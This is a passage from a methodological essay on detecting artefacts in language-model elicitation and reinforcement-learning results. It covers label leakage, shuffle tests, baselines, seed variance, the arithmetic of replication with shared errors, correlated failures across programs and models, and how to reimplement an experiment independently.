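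*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar insensitivity to wrong answers in the training data. Training the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,209 problems raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%. The score still reached 71.8% when 60% of the problems had random wrong answers, and 67.8% when 90% did. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several such counterintuitive claims from the same literature, including that training only on negative samples can match sophisticated reward-based methods.

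A jump far beyond earlier methods is another reason to look closer. Wang and colleagues' headline result is such a jump, since training on a single example improved the model as much as training on all 1,209. The best evidence for suspecting such jumps comes from political science. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* examines 12 studies that predicted civil wars and had complete code and data available. Four of them reported that machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method, and those four were the only ones with errors. If the four studies with errors had been picked at random from the 12, the chance of getting exactly those four would have been 1 in 495. All of the errors were forms of leakage, and none was apparent from the papers' text.

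Finally, the baseline may be lower than published scores for the same model, which anyone can look up. Shao and colleagues report 49.4% for untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, while *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports 64.3%.

### Cheap checks, roughly in order of cost

#### Read the raw outputs

Reading a few dozen prompts and answers takes an afternoon and almost no compute. It can reveal a label leaked into the prompt, and it can show whether the model got a question wrong or never answered it in the required format.

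Wang and colleagues prompted their untrained 1.5B model to put its final answer in a box, a piece of mathematical typesetting that the scoring program looks for, but only about 60% of responses contained one. To check whether the program was missing correct answers outside the box, they had another language model look for a correct answer anywhere in each response. This gave an accuracy of 35.8%, against the program's 36.0%, so the program was not understating accuracy. Many responses never reached a correct answer. About 40% of them contained repetition, often at the end, which may be why.

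Training quickly fixed much of this. After 60 steps, 97% of responses had a box and accuracy had reached 69.8%. In a separate run, rewarding any answer the program could read, right or wrong, raised accuracy to 65.0%. Most of the gain came from learning to finish an answer properly, which helps explain why wrong labels did so little damage.

Shao and colleagues found a different pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. About 65% of its answers contained Python code, which the model could not run. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. After training, even with spurious rewards, the share with code rose to around 90% or more. That increase alone can't explain the full gain from random rewards. If every answer contained code and both accuracies stayed the same, overall accuracy would rise from 49.4% to 60.9%, about half of that gain.

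Reading outputs won't reveal a leak that works outside the prompt, such as ICM's consistency rule. It is also a poor way to detect contamination, because a memorised solution can look just like one the model worked out.

#### Remove the labels

The next step is to delete the labels from the input files, rerun the method and restore the labels only for scoring. The answers can also leak through derived fields (such as ICM's identifiers), file names, or the order of the rows if the correct solution always comes first. It is safer to delete the labels from the raw benchmark and rebuild every later file from that. If the build crashes, the error message shows where the code was using the labels.

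Labels can also leak through the design of the experiment. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) distinguishes eight types of leakage. The last column below adds an equivalent from elicitation that is not in their survey.

| Type of leakage | Typical case | Equivalent in an elicitation experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No separate test set | Testing on the training data | Reporting the best of many prompts by test score |
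| Processing training and test data together | Duplicating rare cases before splitting the data | Normalising activations with averages that include the test set |
| Choosing features on all the data | Keeping the inputs that predict best on the test set | Choosing a probe's layer by test accuracy |
| Duplicates | The same record in both sets | The same question in the prompt and the test |
| Illegitimate features | Predicting high blood pressure from the use of drugs for it | An identifier computed from golden labels |
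| Temporal leakage | Training on data from after the test period | A "forecast" of events that the pretraining data covers |
| Dependent samples | The same patient in both sets | Two answers to one question, split across both sets |
| Biased test sample | Leaving out borderline cases of autism | Leaving out questions on which annotators disagreed |

Kapoor and Narayanan's original survey found leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. Their running list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 papers in 30 fields as of its May 2024 update. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they say they suspect this is a vast underestimate, because systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the studies sampled. The list covers sciences that use machine-learning predictions as evidence, such as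 medicine, so it doesn't give a rate for language-model research.

Deleting labels from files doesn't prevent leakage through the researchers' choices. Wang and colleagues, for example, saved the model every 20 training steps and by default reported the version with the best average on the six test benchmarks. Picking the best of many versions could inflate the trained model's score by luck, and the untrained model had only one version. This can't explain a gain of 37.6 points, but it could matter for a gain of two.

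#### Shuffle the labels

Code that needs a label column will still run if the researcher shuffles the golden labels instead of deleting them. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels among the items before any other step, runs the whole method and scores it against the shuffled labels. These are unrelated to the text, so a method that can't see them should agree with them only by chance.

Take 1,000 yes-or-no items, half of them "yes". Chance is 50%, with a standard error of

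√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.0158, or 1.6 points

A score of 52% is 1.3 standard errors above chance, which is unremarkable. A score of 58% is 5.1 standard errors above, which would happen by chance about once in five million runs, so the shuffled labels must have leaked into the method.

The excess also gives a rough estimate of the leak's size. If the method copies the stored label on a fraction f of the items and is at chance on the rest, then f + (1 − f) × 0.5 = 0.58, so f is 0.16. In the original run, a leak of that size would raise a true accuracy of 60% to about 66%, so it would need fixing but could not explain a score of 90%.

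This calculation is valid only if the items are balanced and independent. If 70% of the labels are "yes" and the method also answers "yes" 70% of the time, they will agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of items without any leak. If the method labels the five answers to each question as a block, there are only 200 independent results. The standard error could then be as large as 3.5 points, which would put 58% only 2.3 standard errors above chance.

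Scoring the same run against the real labels is also worthwhile, because it can catch a leak that scoring against the shuffled labels would miss. A method that doesn't use labels should score as well on the real ones as it did before the shuffle. ICM's rule for TruthfulQA did use them, but only to fix which answers share a label. After a shuffle, the rule would group answers at random, and the method would have to choose between two labellings that were equally likely to match the shuffled labels. Agreement with those labels would therefore stay near 50% despite the leak. But the random groups would also force mistakes, so with five answers per question, even a model that could judge every answer correctly would score only about 69% against the real labels.

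Shuffling only the training labels and testing against the real ones is a different experiment. A model trained from scratch should then score at chance, but a base model that already has the ability may still score above chance, as the random-label prompts in the follow-up to ICM showed. A high score here suggests that the labels contributed little, and is not evidence of leakage.

A contaminated result will still pass the shuffle test, because the model memorised the real answers. The test also doesn't show whether the baseline is too low.

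#### Run a task that the method must fail

For its control, the ICM paper used a preference for poems that mention the sun, which the method had no way to guess. Made-up facts with answers chosen by coin flip would also work. The control should go through the same code as the main experiment, including the data preparation.

For training methods, an even simpler control is a run in which the model can't learn anything. Shao and colleagues set the probability of a random reward to zero, which made every update zero, and confirmed that the model did not change. Wang and colleagues found that scores can change without any training. Their training software saved the untrained 1.5B model at a different numerical precision from the downloaded original. Its score rose from 36.0% to 39.6% on MATH-500 and from 28.1% to 34.7% on AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems. A reported four-point improvement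 could therefore be due entirely to a change in precision.

If a model succeeds on a control whose answers the researchers have just invented, a fault is likely. Failure is less informative about contamination, because the model can't have memorised those answers.

#### Measure the baseline again

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including those by Shao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with scores from the model's developers or from Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported a baseline that was much too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than a properly measured untrained one. They suspect mundane causes, such as badly parsed answers, unsuitable sampling settings, low limits on response length, or no solved examples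 in the prompt.

The table applies their comparison to MATH-500 results from two of the papers, using the higher baselines from Hochlehnert and colleagues. Scores are in per cent, and gains are in percentage points.

| Model and training | Reported before | Reported after | Higher baseline | Reported gain | Gain over higher baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correct rewards (Shao) | 49.4 | 78.5 | 64.3 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
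| 7B, random rewards (Shao) | 49.4 | 70.8 | 64.3 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| 7B, rewards for format only (Shao) | 49.4 | 63.2 | 64.3 | 13.8 | −1.1 |
| 1.5B, one example (Wang) | 36.0 | 73.6 | 51.7 | 37.6 | 21.9 |

The last column mixes scores from two evaluation setups, which is a weakness. The setup in which the untrained model scored 64.3% might also have raised the trained models' scores, so the true gains could be larger. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the untrained 7B model and three other versions trained with reinforcement learning in the same setup. The trained versions scored 12 to 15 points higher, so a gain of about 14 points from correct rewards is believable. It is less clear that random rewards do anything a better prompt wouldn't. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later post by Shao's team, reports that a prompt with irrelevant text raised the untrained 7B model's MATH-500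 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt.

An appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper has a cleaner comparison, because it uses one setup throughout. They put their chosen training problem in the 7B model's prompt, with a solution the model had written, instead of training on it. This raised the untrained model's score from 51.0% to 75.4%, while training on the problem reached 79.2%. Training therefore gained 28.2 points over the original baseline and 3.8 over the prompted one. On the 1.5B model, the prompt reached only 59.0%, and training did clearly better. A standard few-shot baseline would have missed most of the 7B model's gain from prompting, because the Qwen developers' own four examples brought its score to just 59.2%.

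The search for the best prompt should use questions outside the test set. Trying fifty prompts on the test set and keeping the winner makes the baseline too high, which is as much a mistake as making it too low. Even a perfect baseline doesn't correct for any leak in the method's own score.

#### Repeat with several seeds

A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as which token the model samples when several are likely. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 20 seeds each and found that scores on small benchmarks had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The variation was largest on AIME 2024, a maths exam with 30 questions, where one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

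Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, also moved scores by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which limits how many of the less likely tokens the model can choose from, moved them by up to 8. The same model's score on AIME 2024 could differ by 8 points between computing clusters, even after averaging over seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the effect of the evaluation framework (the software that prompts the model and reads its answers) as generally 1 to 2 points, although one of the two models they compared scored 22.2% in one framework and 17.7% in the other.

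Variation between runs can be large enough to look like a real gain. The OpenRS paper reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks for a small reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the three OpenRS versions and their starting model on AIME 2024, using ten seeds and a common setup. The starting model scored 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and the OpenRS versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. None of the differences was significant. With a standard deviation of 4.8, two single runs of the same model would differ by 7 points or more about 30% of the time.

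Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks this small, with sampling settings tuned separately for each model. MATH-500 is steadier. The untrained 7B model's score had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points over three seeds, so luck can't explain the gap between 49.4% and 64.3%. The 1.5B model's score had a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so the 51.7% in the table is much less certain.

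Rerunning the test with new seeds takes fairly little compute, but it measures only the random variation in the model's answers. To measure the variation from training, or from a search like ICM's, the researcher has to repeat the whole method, so this check comes last. More seeds also don't remove a systematic fault. If a result is still surprising after these checks, the main remaining concerns are contamination and hidden coding errors, which a second base model and a second codebase may expose.

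## How much a second codebase and a second base model add to the evidence

Suppose a surprising result passes the quick checks, and a replication with new code on a new base model also scores high. The less likely that second score would be if the first result were an artefact, the more evidence it adds. A leak that exists only in the old code can't raise the new score, so a second high score makes that leak a much less plausible explanation. But if both experiments use the same leaky file, the leak would produce a high score both times, so the second score is no evidence against it.

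The argument has three premises. If the method works, it should usually work again for a different person on a different model. If it doesn't work, the replication should rarely get a high score through a new mistake. And the mistake that produced the first score should not recur in the second experiment. People who call a replication "independent" are usually assuming the third premise, which is also the hardest to check.

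### Which errors each change can expose

The table takes each change by itself, with everything else in the experiment kept the same.

| Source of error | New codebase exposes it? | New base model exposes it? | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked labels | Usually | Rarely | Both codebases may read the same prepared file |
| Training bug | Usually | Rarely | The bug may be in a library that both use |
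| Scoring bug | Usually | Sometimes | People often reuse the old scoring code |
| Weak baseline | Sometimes | Sometimes | Someone has to compare the old and new baselines |
| Contamination | No | Usually | Both models may have trained on the test |
| Quirk of one model family | No | Usually | The new model has to come from another family |
| Flawed task design | No | No | Only a different dataset or task will help |
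| Chance | Usually | Usually | Any repeat with new seeds does the same |
| Selective reporting | Partly | Partly | The replicator may also pick the best of many runs |

A second codebase can share the first one's errors. It could have inherited ICM's TruthfulQA leak through the identifiers in the data file. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, would affect every codebase that trains with it. New code also can't rule out that a result comes from a quirk of the base model, such as the gains Qwen models show from random rewards, because correct code would produce those gains too.

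A replication only partly exposes selective reporting. If researchers tried a method on twenty datasets and published the one where it worked, a replication with a single planned run gives a fair estimate for that dataset but doesn't reveal the other nineteen.

### The arithmetic of a second success

Medical researchers worked out this kind of calculation for statistical findings. In John Ioannidis's *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), the chance that a finding is true depends on how plausible it was beforehand, how often a study would detect a true effect, and how often it would report an effect that doesn't exist.

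In a hypothetical set of 1,000 proposed elicitation methods, 200 work, so the prior probability that a method works is 0.2. An experiment detects a working method with probability 0.8 and reports success for one that doesn't work with probability 0.1. Testing every method once would then give, on average, 160 true successes and 80 false ones, so the probability that a reported success is real is 160/240, or about 0.67. Readers with other estimates can substitute them.

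*Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) extended Ioannidis's argument to show that replication raises the probability that a finding is true. This mattered in genetics, where a survey of claimed links between genes and common diseases found that only six of the 166 links studied three or more times had replicated consistently.

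When all 240 successful experiments are repeated, 128 of the 160 methods that work succeed again. If none of the original errors carry over, only 8 of the 80 false successes happen again, and the probability that a method works, given that it succeeded twice, rises to 128/136, or 0.94.

Some errors will carry over, though. Let s be the chance that the replication shares the error that produced the first result. A shared error produces a high score again for certain, and an unshared one is replaced by the usual 0.1 chance of a new false success. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a second success is if the effect is real than if it is an artefact, is then

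likelihood ratio = 0.8 / (s + 0.1 × (1 − s))

Multiplying this by the odds after the first result (2 to 1) gives the odds after the second.

| Chance that the error is shared (s) | Likelihood ratio of a success | Probability after a success | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.47 |

Even a modest chance of a shared error, s, removes much of a (successful) replication's value as evidence. When s is one in five, the likelihood ratio for a success falls by almost two thirds, and when s is one in two, a success raises the probability that the effect is real only from 0.67 to 0.74. A failure also becomes less informative as s rises, because a shared error would make the replication succeed, so the failures that do occur are more likely to come from bad luck with a real effect.

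More replications add little evidence if they all share the same error. Suppose s is 0.2 because every team uses the same dataset, which may have a shortcut in it. A second successful replication then raises the probability only from 0.85 to 0.86, whereas it would have reached 0.99 if the replications shared no source of error. A new dataset would then add more evidence than a third codebase.

Who does the replication also affects the numbers. A coauthor knows the method and can ask about missing details, so she is more likely to reproduce a real effect, but also more likely to carry over a mistaken assumption. Suppose a coauthor finds a real effect with probability 0.9 and has s = 0.3, while a stranger finds it with probability 0.6 and has s = 0.1. Success then gives nearly the same probability for either, 0.83 for the coauthor and 0.86 for the stranger. But failure by the coauthor lowers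 the probability to 0.24, while failure by the stranger lowers it only to 0.50, because a stranger might well have got the method wrong. So a coauthor, as in the ICM case, isn't obviously the worse choice, especially early on, when the team still wants to find its own mistakes.

### When the effect may be real on only one model

So far, we have treated a result as either real or an artefact. Changing the base model adds another possibility, that the method works on the first model but not on others. Suppose three hypotheses are equally likely after the first result: it is an artefact, it is real but specific to one model, or it is real and general. As before, an experiment succeeds with probability 0.8 where the effect exists and 0.1 where it doesn't, and the experiments share no errors.

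| Experiment and outcome | Artefact | Real, one model only | Real and general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the replication | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| New code and new model, success | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| New code and new model, failure | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| New code on the old model, success | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| New code on the old model, failure | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

If a result replicates when the codebase and the base model are both changed, that single experiment makes it unlikely that the result was an artefact of the original code or specific to the original model. If it doesn't replicate, the result probably isn't general, but those two explanations remain equally likely.

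Running new code on the old model helps distinguish between those two explanations, but it doesn't test whether the result generalizes. If the combined replication has already failed, a success on the old model raises the probability that the result is model-specific to 0.74, and a failure raises the probability that it is an artefact to 0.79.

The best order therefore depends on what the researcher expects. A researcher who trusts the code and wants to know whether the effect is general can change the code and the model at once, while one who suspects a bug should run the new code on the old model first. In practice the choice is often easier, because most of the human work goes into writing the new code, and running it on both models then mainly takes computing time. But the two runs share the new code, so a bug in it could make both fail, and the 0.79 is a little too high.

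The remaining combination, the old code on a new model, takes the least work, but it can mislead. Suppose that any artefact comes from the code and always carries over to the new model. A success then raises the probability of an artefact from 0.33 to 0.53, because a bug would reproduce the result more reliably than a real effect would. The probability of the general hypothesis also rises, from 0.33 to 0.42, and that of the model-specific one falls to 0.05. Getting the same high score on five models with one script is good evidence that the score doesn't depend on the model, but a bug in the script remains a good explanation.

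### Separately written programs can fail together

Engineers of safety-critical software faced the problem of shared errors decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs the versions side by side and takes the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote an anti-missile program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs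 on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Many pairs of programs never failed together, but a program from the University of California at Irvine failed all 323 of the tests that one from the University of Virginia failed. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. The s in the earlier calculation was therefore close to 0 for some pairs and 1 for this one, and no one could have predicted which pairs would have a high s from how the programs had been written.

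About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Programmers at different universities made the same mistakes, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them, so neither shared teaching nor inexperience explains them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder and lead different people to the same mistake.

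Some proponents of N-version programming disputed Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that the critics had misdescribed what they did. They had tested only one application, in programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and did not claim that N-version programming never works.

The experiment's results also apply only partly to elicitation. The shared faults affected rare inputs, and a bug that changes one answer in a thousand can't turn 60% accuracy into 90%, so the factor of ten shouldn't be carried over. But in elicitation too, people who never speak to each other can make the same mistake at the same hard step, such as splitting related examples between the training and test sets.

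*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification and the same number of tests, one million. Combining five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entrance test. The programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

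The two studies disagree about what caused the shared faults. Knight and Leveson thought that none came from the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier study ran into ambiguities. Ron and colleagues traced many of the agents' shared failures to places where the same specification is hard or ambiguous. In a machine-learning replication, the specification is the original paper, which has seldom been debugged as thoroughly. If two people fill a gap in the paper with the same wrong guess, their codebases will agree even though both are faulty.

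Coding agents also make a second codebase easy to produce. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Combining five solutions by majority vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the solutions, that share was below 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt. If an agent wrote the original code, a replicator should therefore use a different model, since asking the same one to start again in a new language would probably achieve little.

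Imperfect independence is still useful. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, the average program failed 387 times, while the average voting group of three programs failed 131 times. About two thirds of the possible groups never failed.

### Different models can make the same mistakes

Base models from different companies are not separate samples either. Their developers train them on overlapping text, often with similar methods.

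In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more. Choosing a model from another family therefore helps, but most of the agreement remains. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for developer and architecture. This is a problem for elicitation, because the second model should be strong enough to have the ability being elicited. Developer names can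 also be a misleading guide to independence. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

These percentages can't be used directly as s. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which divides the number of shared wrong answers by the number of questions that at least one model gets wrong. Suppose two models each miss 30 questions out of 100, 20 of which are the same, and they give the same wrong answer to 12 of those 20. Kim and colleagues' measure gives 12/20, or 60%, while the stricter one gives 12/40, or 30%. If one model is wrong, the chance that the other makes the same mistake is 12/30, or 40%.

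Other kinds of task show the same tendency. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so agreement among models did not guarantee a correct answer. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

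*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The correlation was 0.78 after removing questions with signs that the answers had leaked into the training data, so leakage doesn't explain it.

Different models tend to give similar replies even when a request has no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Most of the metaphors compared time to a river or a weaver. Across all requests, the average similarity between two models' replies was 71–82% on a measure of meaning. Random pairs of replies scored 10–20%, but Jiang and colleagues warn that this isn't a fair comparison, since any two replies to the same request will have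 something in common. They suggest shared data sources or training on other models' output as possible causes, but could not test either because developers keep the details private.

How much correlated mistakes weaken a replication depends on the type of error. Shared wrong answers can't by themselves produce a false success, because they lower both models' scores against the golden labels. A false success on both models requires a common way of getting the right answers, such as the same contaminated web pages or a shortcut that both easily notice. Correlated mistakes make shared training data and habits more plausible, but that is indirect evidence. Many of the models in these studies have also been post-trained as assistants, which may have made them more or less alike than their base models.

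The evidence is more direct when a language model helps decide which answers are correct. Kim and colleagues had language models judge other models' answers and found that the judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. If the ICM coauthor tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on the GSM8K labels that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had helped produce, changing the base model may have added a shared source of error that the Llama experiment didn't have.

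### Whether varied evidence is always stronger

Philosophers of science call the principle behind this the variety-of-evidence thesis. It holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than the same amount of uniform evidence. The thesis has exceptions.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found some with a simple model. An instrument is reliable with probability r, in which case it always reports the truth. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability a whatever the truth is. A scientist who wants to check one consequence of a hypothesis can take two readings from one instrument or one reading from each of two. If both readings are positive, two instruments give more support only when

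1 − 2 × (1 − a) × (1 − r) > 0

Two positive reports from separate instruments can support a hypothesis less than two from the same instrument, but only if r, the probability that an instrument works, and a, the probability that a broken one gives a positive report, are both below one half. In one of their examples, r and a are both 0.2 and the hypothesis starts at a probability of 0.50. Two positive reports raise it to 0.80 if they come from one instrument and to 0.77 if they come from separate instruments. A broken instrument reports at random and would be unlikely to give two positives in a row, so a second positive from the same instrument is evidence that it works.

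In an elicitation experiment the instrument is the codebase, and broken code doesn't usually behave like a randomiser, since a script that leaks the labels leaks them every time. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) makes this kind of objection to the model and replaces the randomiser with an instrument biased in a fixed direction. With the numbers from the example, the first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.65. A second positive report from the same instrument doesn't change it, but one from a separate instrument raises it to 0.77.

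Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, then combined biased instruments with the choice between testing the same consequence of a hypothesis twice and testing two different ones. If a new codebase is a new instrument, and success on a new base model is a new consequence, their four cases match the four ways of repeating an experiment. Their results compare how strongly two successes support the hypothesis:

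- A new codebase always gives more support than the old one, whether or not the base model changes.
- Changing both the codebase and the model always gives more support than changing neither.
- Changing the model sometimes gives less support than keeping it, with either the old code or the new.

The exception for models is easiest to see with shared code. Claveau and Grenier give an example in which the instrument is reliable with probability 0.75 and a broken one gives positive reports a third of the time. Each consequence holds with probability 0.33 if the hypothesis is true and 0.01 if it is false. One success raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79, but a success on a second consequence with the same instrument lowers it to 0.67. In elicitation, this corresponds to a case where even a good method would work on only one model in three, so two successes in a row with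 the same script look more like the output of a script that always reports success.

New code reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. In another of their examples, a success with a new instrument raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.66 to 0.85 if it tests the same consequence again, but only to 0.79 if it tests a different one. Such reversals occur in 18% of the model's possible settings with separate instruments and 28% with a shared one, though nobody knows how often real experiments have those settings.

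If an elicitation method works on nearly all capable base models, it should work on the next one, so trying it on a second model is a good test of that claim. For the weaker claim that the method works on a few models, repeating the experiment on the original model with new code can be stronger evidence.

It is less settled whether the thesis holds when instruments are only partly independent. Claveau and Grenier found further cases in which making two instruments somewhat more independent lowered the support for the hypothesis, even when the instruments were probably reliable. They conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (Landes, 2020) argues that their measure of partial independence, taken from Claveau's earlier paper, is inconsistent. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence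 in Scientific Inference* (2023) objects that both earlier models treat reports from unreliable instruments as carrying no information. Faulty elicitation code often still gives some information. For example, if a leak affects a few per cent of the examples, the score still mostly reflects what the model can do.

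## Reimplementing the experiment in a separate codebase

New code adds evidence only where its errors are independent of the old code's. Most new machine learning code relies heavily on existing code, so a researcher can write a new elicitation script from scratch and still use the same training library, data file and scoring program as the original team.

### How separate the new code is

| What is new | What the new version still shares with the original |
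|---|---|
| Scripts | Training library, text-generation software, data files, scoring program |
| Scripts and training framework | Low-level libraries, often the text-generation software, data files, scoring program |
| Scripts, framework, data handling and scoring | The published description, the benchmark's questions and golden labels, the lowest-level libraries |

Rewriting the scripts can reveal a mistake in the method, such as a search that reads the label column, but not a fault in the training library. Changing frameworks may not reveal such a fault either, because different frameworks can use the same library. OpenRLHF, a popular post-training framework, uses vLLM to generate text, DeepSpeed to train and Hugging Face's Transformers to load models. The frameworks TRL and LLaMA-Factory can also train through DeepSpeed. A replicator who switches between these frameworks may still be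 running the same optimizer code, even if every command is different. She should therefore compare the two codebases' dependencies before choosing a framework.

The replicator should rebuild the dataset from the raw benchmark to avoid inheriting a leak from a prepared file, as could have happened with ICM's TruthfulQA data. Scoring code is easy to rewrite when the answer is True or False, and harder when a program has to find a number in a page of working.

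She could also introduce a mistake in any part she rewrites. A failed replication is therefore harder to interpret after a complete rewrite, although a successful one is more convincing.

### Writing the specification

The replicator first writes a specification from the paper, which should contain everything a stranger would need to run the experiment: the dataset version and split, the exact prompts, the training settings, the stopping rule, and how to sample, read and score the answers. Papers rarely give all of this, so she lists each gap with her guess at the missing detail. Where a gap looks important, she tries a second guess to see if the score changes.

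The gaps can be large even when the original code is public. *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) rebuilt a system that distinguishes human writing from machine writing. The original paper describes a random split between training and validation data, but the released code splits them by topic. The paper also describes stopping at the first pass through the data that comes within 0.01 of the best score, but the code always makes 20 passes. Some of the code was missing, two Spanish language models were no longer available, and two major versions of the Transformers library gave slightly different outputs.

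On English texts, one configuration of the system had a published score of 0.740 on a scale from 0 to 1. The released code, after minor repairs, gave 0.603, and the reimplementation gave 0.810. Either result alone would have made the published score look wrong, too high in the first case and too low in the second. Skurla and colleagues point out that the released code may not be the version that produced the published score.

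### Who may see the original code

A replicator who reads the original code first will tend to copy its choices, including its mistakes. To avoid this, someone who has never seen the original code can write the new version and send questions to a teammate who knows it. They should keep the questions and answers in writing. The answers can describe what the experiment does, but shouldn't include files or code.

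If the ICM coauthor had asked which TruthfulQA answers may share a label, an accurate reply would have revealed that the consistency rule used golden labels.

### The order of the runs

1. Reproduce the baseline. This needs none of the method's own code, and other groups have often published a score for the same model.
2. Reproduce the ceiling by prompting or training with golden labels. This tests the training and scoring code before anything unusual depends on it.
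3. Run the method with the settings in the specification.
4. Compare intermediate quantities with the original team's logs.
5. Compare the final scores.
6. Open the original code and trace any differences that remain.

The comparison covers the intermediate quantities before the final scores because a matching score is a strong reason to stop looking for differences, even though it can be a coincidence. Two programs that both score 90% on 1,000 True-or-False items could agree on every item or disagree on as many as 200, and comparing their answers item by item shows how many differ.

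For training, the most useful numbers to compare are the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training text, and the gradient norm, which is the overall size of the gradient. The gradient determines how far and in which direction each weight is adjusted. If both codebases give the same batch of examples to the same untrained model, with random features such as dropout switched off, the losses and gradient norms should each agree closely. This check takes minutes, and if one program loses part of the batch, the numbers will usually differ at the first step.

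These comparisons only work on the same base model. A replicator who plans to use a different one should still run the new code briefly on the original model, if she has access to it. Otherwise, if her loss differs, she can't tell whether the model or a bug caused the difference.

When the researcher opens the original code, she should keep a record of her unmodified result and change one thing at a time. If she adjusts her code until the results match, the replication will lose most of its independence. She should also decide before opening the original code how close the results must be to count as a match.

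### Two bugs that weakened a baseline

In 2025, several groups proposed new ways to train language models to reason about maths. The standard pipeline first uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions from a stronger model, then reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. The new "mixed-policy" methods combine both in one stage.

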